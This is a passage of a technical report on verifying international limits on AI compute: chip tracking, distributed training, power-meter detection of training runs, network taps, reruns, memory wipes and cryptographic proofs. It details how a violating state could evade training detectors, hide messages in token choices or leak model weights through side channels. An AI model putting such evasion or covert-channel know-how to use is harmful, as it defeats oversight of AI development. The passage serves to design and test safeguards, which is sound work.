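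Tracking also limits the damage from an imperfect search. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, a state's hidden stock cannot grow. The chips in it will age and some will fail. If 5 per cent failed every year, a stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 77,000 in five years.

This argument is weakest at the opening count, because a state that expected to sign could divert chips beforehand, when doing so broke no rule. An ageing stock also becomes more dangerous if better algorithms reduce the computation needed faster than the chips wear out. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 77,000 old H100s could do after five years what would have taken more than 18 million at the start. Rival states may therefore want factory and sales records going back several years, and may want to start collecting them before they agree on anything else.

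For the same reason, Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend dropping the other sub-problems to focus on searching for hidden sites. More money might not make small sites visible. Inspectors could make faster progress by securing the factories and tracing the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave fewer chips to search for.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might avoid having a large site by using distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on different parts of the data and exchange results over longer distances. Ordinary training uses thousands of chips in one building, linked by very fast connections. Sending a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, over a connection of one gigabit a second takes nearly half an hour, which is far too slow if the groups have to exchange everything after each step.

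Researchers have found ways to send much less data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that needed about 100 times less bandwidth, which would cut the half-hour transfer to about 16 seconds. Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres, and that distributed training undermines this assumption.

It also exposed a loophole in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft counts separate chips towards its limit of 16 H100-equivalents if they work together. An evader could still place thousands of small groups of chips, or nodes, in different buildings. If inspectors found one, its owner could claim it was a legal cluster unconnected to any others.

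MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such a network and a change to the draft treaty. The draft would now also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because each node has to hold a large model, or a large piece of one, while it trains. In the simulation, the extra limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes.

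MIRI argues that other states would then almost certainly discover the network. It would need tens of thousands of nodes, and any of the technicians who visited them might reveal it. The initial chip count would leave few spare chips for building it. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, where network traffic might lead inspectors from one node to the others.

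The more nodes a hidden network has, the more likely it is that at least one will be discovered. If each node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, a network of 20,000 nodes has an 86 per cent chance of having at least one discovered. But this depends on the very low registration limit. If an agreement required registration only above 1,000 H100-equivalents, an evader could put 20,000 chips into 20 nodes, and the chance would be 0.2 per cent at the same rate per node. Larger nodes would be easier to notice, though at 1 MW each they would still be well below the size that Clymer's program could recognise.

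MIRI's case has other weak points. The simulation extends published results to networks much larger than anyone has tried, so the true cost could be higher or lower. A government could put nodes in places where it already controls access and staff them with people it trusts, which would make each node less likely to be exposed and the nodes' chances of exposure less independent. Finding one node might not expose the rest, because the operator could disguise its traffic.

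Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a violator needs, and usually increases it, because slow connections leave chips idle some of the time. Spreading the chips out would hide them from satellites, but the violator would still have to obtain them without any registry recording them. A network of 20,000 nodes with ten chips each would need 200,000 unrecorded chips.

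## What power meters can reveal about declared chips

A violator that cannot obtain unrecorded chips may misuse the ones it has declared. The verifier knows where these are, so it only has to find out what they are doing. The chips' own records of power use, temperature and activity are not enough, because the prover's software could report false numbers or replay ones from an earlier, permitted job.

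An off-chip sensor, such as a power meter clamped around a supply cable, avoids this weakness. Its readings do not pass through anything the prover controls, and every calculation uses electricity. Baker and colleagues say that states could fit such sensors to existing data centres. If states relied instead on security features inside the chips and these proved flawed, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A meter can also be simple enough for both states to take apart and inspect, which would help reassure the prover that it is not a spying device.

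A verifier could use a power meter to estimate how much computation the chips did and compare it with the declared total, or to find out whether any of the work was training. Meters look much more promising for recognising training than for measuring computation.

### How much computation ran

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Their measure, β (beta), is the largest hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the declared machine's capacity. If β is 0.1, the machine could be doing hidden work equal to a tenth of its capacity, and the reading would still be consistent with the prover's declaration.

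β can be large because some operations take much more energy than others. The power a chip draws is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations it does each second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The verifier sees only P. Suppose that a chip draws 300 watts and 80 of these are overhead. The other 220 watts could supply 100 trillion operations a second at 2.2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 200 trillion at 1.1 picojoules. Both are realistic. On the A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured costs from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules in a single number format.

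Number format has the biggest effect on energy per operation. Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and in these tests the choice changed the energy per operation about 13-fold. The values of the numbers changed it nearly twofold. Across all the tests, the operations that used the most energy took about 25 times as much as those that used the least.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. A prover that declares very little work has plenty of time for hidden work but little declared energy use to mask it, while one whose declared work fills the machine has no time left. The worst case for the verifier is in between, when declared work takes up about 42 per cent of capacity.

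In that case, β is 1.16 for a verifier that has a power meter and has confirmed the number format of the declared work. β can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared format, and an A100 can do twice as many operations per second in a shorter format. A power meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole declared capacity.

This figure is an upper limit that assumes the violator has every advantage at once, which may not be possible in any real job. In tests on an actual A100, Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide work equal to 0.41 of its capacity, so the true worst case for that chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. They think anyone secretly training a frontier model would very probably use the longer 16-bit formats, which would lower the upper limit to 0.66.

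The limit falls further if the verifier knows more. In the next table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column is a rough illustration that applies the A100 results to 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations it could miss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
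| The energy that the declared work needs, from rerunning it under known conditions | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips were warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

If the compute threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier could rule out a violation at this site within the year under the strictest assumptions, but not with the meter and the number format alone. At a site ten times as large, the verifier could not rule out an illegal run even under the strictest assumptions. A power meter by itself is far less precise than the inspectors in the earlier example, who could measure a site's computation to within 2 per cent.

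Nobody can yet meet the conditions for a β of 0.34. A verifier can rerun the declared work to find how much energy it should need, but only if they know how fast the prover's chips were running, because higher clock speeds usually need a higher voltage and so more energy per operation. Chips could report their speed through a secure channel, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready. Without one, β stays at about 1, so rerunning the work does little to narrow the power estimate.

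The figure of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's chips needing almost the same energy as the prover's. The energy use of several A100s matched to within 2 or 3 per cent, but β might be about 0.54 for chips from different makers.

The two lowest figures depend on assumptions about the violator. The researchers ran part of a real language model and found that its operations used about five times as much energy as the least energy-intensive ones the chip could do. If hidden work uses that much energy per operation, far less of it fits into the unexplained energy. They do not claim that all useful work uses this much, and a verifier could not check whether the hidden work does. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead, and a trusted on-site measurement of it would cut β from 0.059 to 0.030.

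Every row also holds only if the declared work really happened, which a meter cannot confirm. The energy readings came from a counter inside the A100. An external meter would also register cooling and power-supply losses, which would make β larger. Kimpson and colleagues also have no method for calculating β for thousands of chips behind one meter, where the prover could choose how to divide the declared work among them. The table simply multiplies by 10,000, which ignores that choice.

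### The rhythm of training

Training is easier to recognise than to measure. Its power use follows a regular cycle because the chips process a batch of data together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. During the exchange, an H100's power use falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting electricity grids from these swings. Thousands of chips pause at nearly the same moment, so the cycle is visible in a whole building's power supply. Inference has cycles too, but they blur together because users' requests start and finish at different times.

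The main difficulty for the detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, is that the beat's frequency wanders. Every chip must wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent when the frequency wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

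The researchers instead use a line tracker, a technique from sonar that can follow a changing tone. It works on five minutes of meter readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
3. It finds the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump from one frequency to another.
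4. It flags training if the average score along the path is above a set level.

A drifting beat scores well because the path can follow it. The random power swings of inference may be just as large, but no single path can follow them for long.

At a simulated site whose operator had declared only inference, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training runs from a single five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It came within four percentage points of a benchmark that was given the average power patterns of training and inference, so a better detector would gain little against an operator who does not conceal training.

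The meter needs to take at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Cheap instruments can do this, but a data centre's existing ones may not. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a company's monitoring system that reads its critical power equipment every three seconds at best. The verifier would therefore have to install its own meter, which it would want to do anyway.

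With 288 five-minute recordings a day, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per recording would mean about three false alarms daily at a compliant site. The researchers therefore combine evidence from successive recordings and raise an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely at a compliant site. They set the threshold so that a compliant site has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, there were three false alarms.

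### What it costs to hide the beat

The researchers tested eight kinds of evasion at 46 settings. At 43 of these settings, the tracker detected training in at least 95 per cent of the five-minute recordings. The strongest evasion hid training in 73 per cent of recordings, but longer monitoring caught most of the training runs that used it. The verifier caught 44 per cent of them within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day.

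Watching for longer would not catch the remaining runs, because recordings of the same run are not independent checks. Some runs were easy to spot and others were nearly invisible all day, depending on their rhythm. The tracker flagged 15 of the 200 runs in 2 per cent of recordings or fewer, barely more often than it would flag a compliant site. The researchers expect their rule would never raise an alarm for 25 of the runs.

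Even so, evasion makes training much less efficient. With the strongest evasion, the chips run as fast as before, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation, so it needs 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Retuning the training process reduced the extra compute to 81 per cent. A weaker evasion needed 267 per cent more compute, and the verifier caught every run that used it within six hours.

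These results come from simulated power traces and have not been tested at a real data centre. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. A verifier would have to recalibrate the alarm level at each site, using a period when it knew no training was taking place.

The estimate of extra compute comes from training a model with 30 million parameters, or weights, on one A100. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and nobody knows whether evasion would increase their compute by as much. A standard formula predicted that the weaker evasion would take 163 per cent more compute, but the experiment found 267 per cent, so theory is not yet a reliable guide. The researchers may also have missed better evasions.

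### Other causes of a regular beat

A regular beat in a chip's power draw can come from work other than training. The researchers tested three more elaborate detectors on recordings of five kinds of work that involved no training, and each detector labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings as training. The work mistaken for training included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Better software cannot fully solve this, because no detector can distinguish two jobs by power draw alone if they draw power in the same pattern.

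Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with vibrations from their own equipment, so they keep lists of known frequencies to ignore. A verifier could do the same for each data centre. But a violator that knew the list might try to hide its activity at those frequencies, so the verifier would still need to investigate some of the signals that match the list.

A bigger complication is that the reference agreement allows undeclared training runs below the threshold, and these also make power draw rise and fall rhythmically. The tracker can detect training but can't measure the size of a run, and the power reading gives only a loose upper limit on the total. The tracker is therefore most useful at sites that have declared no training. States could make it more useful by agreeing to reserve certain buildings for inference, where any training would be a violation.

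The verifier also has to put the meter in the right place. Sudden swings in power can damage the grid, so engineers are designing equipment that stores energy in each server rack and releases it to smooth out the swings. With *EasyRider*'s design, a meter on the grid side would record a gradual change over thirty seconds or more. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10-kilowatt prototype from $3,500 of parts. At that price, the parts for a 10-megawatt site would cost about $3.5 million, or roughly 1 per cent of what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025.

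An honest operator might install such equipment for the sake of the grid and unintentionally erase the beat. A meter at the building's grid connection would then do little to detect training. A meter between the storage and the chips would still work, and so would one on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the beat. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs many meters close to the chips instead of one at the edge of the site. An agreement should therefore specify where the meters go and require notice of any change to the power supply.

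### Measuring closer to the chip

Sensors nearer the chip can detect much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second. They ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a program to sort five-second recordings into training, inference and other work. The most recognisable part of training was the update to the model's weights.

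In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read the chips' own counters once a second on nine Nvidia chip models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then improved their detector to catch the disguised training.

| | Facility meter | Probe on a chip's power cables | Counters inside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
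| Evidence | Simulation | One H200 | Nine chip models, with up to eight chips together |
| Without evasion | At least 96% of training caught, 1% false alarms | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 98.2% sorted correctly, 3.06% false alarms |
| Hardest evasion, new to the detector | 27% of recordings caught, but 87% of runs within a day | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% caught |
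| Whom the verifier must trust | Nobody but itself | Nobody but itself | The prover, unless new hardware protects the counters |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different workloads and evasions. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for the other three evasions they tried. The four evasions reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a disguised run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. These measurements, made on a real chip, support the simulated study's finding that hiding carries a large performance penalty.

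Rahman and Tajdari's range of 43 to 87 per cent is for evaders who had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the detector. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. That is encouraging, because a run near the threshold would need thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight at a time.

These results are of little use against a state that can forge the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need protected counters, a signed channel to the verifier and secure monitoring software. Their method is closer to practical use for rented chips, where the customer does not control the hardware and the cloud provider does the checking. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to do without trusted counters by measuring the chip's timing and memory behaviour, which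 changes with how heavily the chip is used. Kimpson and colleagues object that such tests still run on the prover's hardware.

An external probe avoids this problem, but it requires access to individual chips and probably regular visits from inspectors. It can be slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's, since their detector was still about 95 per cent accurate with 38,000 readings a second.

It is less clear how well a detector trained in one laboratory would work elsewhere. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors on new recordings from the same type of chip. One mistook every recording of a model reading users' prompts for training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. A verifier should not expect 97 per cent accuracy at a site it has never tested.

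### Checking for undeclared work instead

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* presents a detector trained only on declared work. Inspectors first record the chip's current while it does each declared job, and the detector then flags new readings that don't match these recordings. Because it needs no examples of cheating, the verifier doesn't have to guess how a violator would disguise training.

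In the test, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. During continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Under an agreement based on declarations, this may be what the verifier wants to know, and the workloads that confuse the other detectors matter less because the prover would have to declare them. However, this approach requires more paperwork and reduces privacy. A commercial data centre may run many models under changing demand, and inspectors would have to record all of them. When the recordings left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all of it.

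The recordings must also contain only declared work. If training takes place while inspectors are making them, the detector can learn to accept it and later miss hidden training. Inspectors would need to witness the recording sessions and spread them over several days, because a detector built from one day's recording wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. They should also run known training from time to time, including kinds that are hard to tell from the declared work, to check that the detector still flags it.

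So far the evidence comes from one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 1,000 chips with a probe each would set off more than 100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to sample chips or combine their readings.

### What a meter adds to deterrence

A meter raises both the chance of detection and the cost of evasion. In the simplest earlier example, where evasion was free, deterrence required a 50 per cent chance of detection. Suppose the compute for the illegal run costs 3, on the scale where the gain and the penalty are both 10. Evasion that needs 93 per cent more compute then adds about 2.8 to the violator's costs, and the required chance of detection falls to 36 per cent. The simulated detector caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day.

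Evasion would also make the run longer. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 558 days instead of 289. If the alarm comes on the first day, the other state has more than a year to respond before the model is finished.

However, 87 per cent is the chance of an alarm, and the prover may have an innocent explanation for it. If inspectors could confirm only half of the correct alarms, the chance of a proven violation would be about 44 per cent. That is still above 36 per cent, but it leaves little margin if the detector works less well in a real data centre than in a simulation. The figure also covers only synchronised training at declared sites.

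Measuring the total computation adds less for now. With β between 0.41 and 1.16, a violator that escapes the rhythm detector could still do a lot of hidden work. The most useful improvement may be learning more about the permitted work. A verifier that could confirm which declared jobs had run would know how much machine time, if any, they left for other work.

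## Checking declared work with network taps, recomputation and on-chip records

The most direct way for a verifier to check whether a declared job really ran is to run it again and see whether it gives the same result. A power meter cannot show this. Rerunning everything would take a second data centre, so a verifier would rerun only a small random sample. For this to work, the prover must be unable to change its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked. The prover will also want to keep its models and its customers' data secret.

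### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind. Each chip's firmware, the software built into it, would pause the chip at random moments and save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The moments have to be random because the prover could otherwise swap in a harmless model just before each snapshot.

The chip would also store a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. It therefore works as a commitment, which fixes what the data were without revealing them.

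For every training run, the prover would keep a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order and the full weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes of weight snapshots stored on them and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each snapshot. They would then rerun a few segments of the training, starting from one saved set of weights and checking that training on the stated data produces weights close to the next saved set. These checks would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier would learn only whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules.

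Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors take a new sample every month. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a run, Shavit's formula comes to roughly

885 × C / D chips a year

where C is the number of chips the prover owns and D is the number of chip-days the run takes. At full speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.16 million H100-days, so inspectors would need to examine about 765 chips a year if the prover owned a million H100s. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to examine ten times as many. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the violator, because inspectors would then have more chances to find each one.

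Snapshots taken before a run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation, so these figures apply to a run that continues to twice the limit. To catch violations earlier, a verifier could aim to detect a smaller run and examine more chips.

A prover might try to invent a transcript that fits a snapshot. For example, it could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, which the verifier can check. The prover could also commit to its training data in advance, though this is difficult when a model generates its own data as it learns. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit left the search for a reliable one to future work.

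The scheme also depends on firmware inside chips that the prover owns. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and inspectors would have to look for the damage afterwards. Older chips may lack the necessary protections.

### From a request to a verdict

MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* moves the record-keeping out of the chips and onto the cables. This allows a verifier to use it with existing chips, and to check inference as well as training. The paper is a working draft that asks readers to find its mistakes. It follows a single request through the system:

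1. A customer's request enters a group of AI servers through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. A network tap on the cable calculates a hash of each batch of data passing through. The tap does not separate the request from other traffic, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive them. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
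4. The prover keeps the original data and a list showing which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room in the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the original data for those hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the job.
7. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a small computer cluster in the room. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the job and tests it against the agreed rules.
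8. If the clusters agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have misdescribed the job, or some equipment may be faulty. If the clusters disagree with each other, no verdict is released and someone has to investigate.

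The taps make the results of a secret training run on the monitored servers hard to use, though they do not directly prevent the run. The prover would have to copy the finished model out, or send it questions and read its answers. Either way, the cable would carry data that no declared job could explain.

The MIRI overview aims to catch more than the reference agreement would forbid. Its hardest case is a prover that secretly uses a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as an online deception campaign. To catch this, its system records the model's input and output text, while a simpler system might record only the total computation.

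### What both sides have to trust

The only parts that both sides must trust are simple physical ones. A fibre splitter can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Engineers can make a link one-way by leaving out the receiver at one end and the laser at the other. Both sides also rely on the enclosures, and on guards and cameras to stop anyone from tampering with the equipment or bypassing the taps.

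Only one side needs to trust each processor, because the other side can check its output. According to the MIRI overview, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can alter a chip during manufacture without changing its layout, and even an electron microscope may not reveal the alteration.

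The verifier may still have to do the reruns on powerful AI chips that it does not trust. The verifier's own simple computer would then give those chips the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

The taps face a similar problem with random numbers. Internet traffic contains fields where a prover could hide messages, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes overwriting them with random values. Whoever chose those values could also use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two numbers.

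The MIRI overview leaves some difficult questions out of scope, including how to install the system securely, how to power the taps, how much hidden computation would matter, and what an investigation would involve after a mismatch. Like any check on declared chips, the system would not detect anything at a hidden site.

### How many jobs to rerun

If rerunning a false record always exposes it, the formula for repeated checks, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, also gives the chance that n random reruns catch at least one false record, where q is the share of records that are false. As with counting chips, the total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than n. The last column of the table uses the MIRI overview's estimate that 200,000 AI chips might handle 17 billion requests a day.

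| Records rerun | 1% of records false | 0.1% of records false | One false record among 17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1 in 170 million |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1 in 57 million |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1 in 17 million |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 1 in 5.7 million |

A large training run is hard to hide behind false records because it takes up so much of a site's work. In a year, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of useful work. If the prover described a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as inference, and each record covered the same amount of computation, about 8 per cent of the records would be false. The verifier would need fewer than 40 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one false record. With ten million H100s, the verifier would need about 3,800.

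Random reruns are very unlikely to catch a single small violation, such as one request for help with a biological weapon. This matters little under the reference agreement, which covers only large runs. Enforcing a ban on particular uses would require another way to choose which records to examine.

The reruns themselves can take little computation. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 typical requests to a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a fragment of text) would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in under three hours. About 30 ordinary processors imitating an AI chip's rounding might do it in a day.

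A sample can only contain work that the prover has recorded. To detect unrecorded work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting", in which the prover lists everything its chips did, the verifier confirms a sample, and the prover shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The verifier also has to check how long the declared jobs should have taken, because a prover could exaggerate their running time to hide other work.

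### When a rerun gives a different answer

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original. A tiny difference can change which token a model chooses, and every token after that. In one experiment, researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, on settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different answers.

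One solution is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the prover and verifier use the same random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices. The verifier feeds the whole answer back into the model and compares each token with the one the model would have chosen. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to use less memory. A small change to the model's randomness setting was harder to detect when the verifier had to allow for two kinds of chip.

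A prover could use the remaining freedom to hide messages in its choice of tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that this allows about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and that the violator controls every answer, but it is still a good reason to want exact reruns.

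To allow exact reruns, Cankaya proposes that the prover record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya also built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chip types. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-weight model, it reproduced the chips' intermediate results exactly, including all 71 million values compared in one of the more complicated parts.

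These tests covered only inference. Training more often uses operations that add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the results can vary from run to run. Developers can replace these operations with repeatable ones, and an agreement could require them to. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another approach, which reruns blocks of training separately and accepts small numerical differences. The reruns happen in a protected area of a processor, so the approach depends on that protection holding.

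### What taps can miss

A tap records only the traffic that passes it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares several places to put one:

| Position of the tap | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers, commands and files going in or out | Work whose results stay inside |
| Storage network | Training data and saved models | Calculations between saves |
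| Network between AI chips | Intermediate results that the chips exchange | Traffic within a server or rack, if the tap is farther out |

Network taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its price. Taps inside it would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, even if they recorded only random samples, because chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Connections within a rack often use copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. Cankaya expects suitable equipment to take at least a year to reach production.

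Baker and colleagues think that tapping an individual chip's links to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Those links carry terabytes a second, compared with about 100 gigabytes a second for links between servers, and have less open designs.

For inference, a verifier could treat a few hundred chips as one unit and tap only the cables going in and out. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or put taps inside it. A growing share of training also consists of inference, because many models learn from answers they have generated. A system that only separates training from inference would therefore miss some of the computation that goes into training.

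#### Wiping the memory

A prover doing hidden work inside the boundary still has to store the results somewhere, so a verifier could require it to wipe its machines regularly. The prover fills the memory with data calculated from a number the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time for the prover to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. The prover can answer reliably only if it has overwritten nearly everything.

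Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of this method. Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, along with an attached disk. From tests on a server with H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping the memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. The one Amodo tested was rated to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than a day.

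If a wipe erased all hidden progress, weekly wipes would limit a secret run on 10,000 H100s to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anything the prover loaded afterwards would have to pass a network tap. The chips would lose less than 1 per cent of their working time if each wipe took 43 minutes, but about 14 per cent if it took a day.

The whole system has to be wiped at once, or the prover could move a hidden model from one machine to another. Amodo hopes to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped on each machine for essential software. But 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers, and a gigabyte on each would add up to enough space for a large model, so the verifier would also have to check what was in the unwiped space.

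#### Going around the cables

A prover could try to send results out by radio, through the power lines or as sound. The MIRI overview suggests using shielding, filters and jamming to keep these leaks below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. Taps and shielding are therefore much better at stopping a prover from sending out a secretly trained model than at stopping it from sending out the model's answers to a few important questions.

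### Mathematical proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The prover uses cryptography to show the verifier that a certain model turned a certain input into a certain output, without revealing the model or any other private data.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments, if the prover had to repeat the whole procedure for each token.

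The MIRI overview is more hopeful because it considers proving only a sample of finished requests, each in a single pass. A prover that used 100 of its 200,000 chips to produce proofs could make about 11,000 a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, if the computing needed for each proof keeps growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

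zkLLM also replaces the chip's rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, so its results do not exactly match those of the original job. Putting exact imitation of a chip's rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a faster alternative that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It checks a few random parts of the calculation, which can show that the result is approximately right but cannot guarantee every step. It applies only to inference.

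### Records and limits inside the chip

Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. A chip could sign records of its own use, as in Shavit's scheme, or stop working without a valid licence. Under offline licensing, each licence would permit a fixed amount of computation, and the owner would need a new one once that amount was used up. The chip would check the licence itself, so it would not need a constant internet connection.

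*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's work against agreed rules. One proposed use is to count the FLOP of a job spread across many chips. The design is flexible because the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

| Option | What manufacturers would have to make | What tampering could undermine it |
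|---|---|---|
| Signed usage records | Chips with a protected key and firmware that nobody can replace with an older version | Stealing the key to forge records, or disabling the record-keeping |
| Offline licensing | Chips with a protected usage counter and circuits that stop unlicensed work | Resetting the counter, bypassing the check or forging licences |
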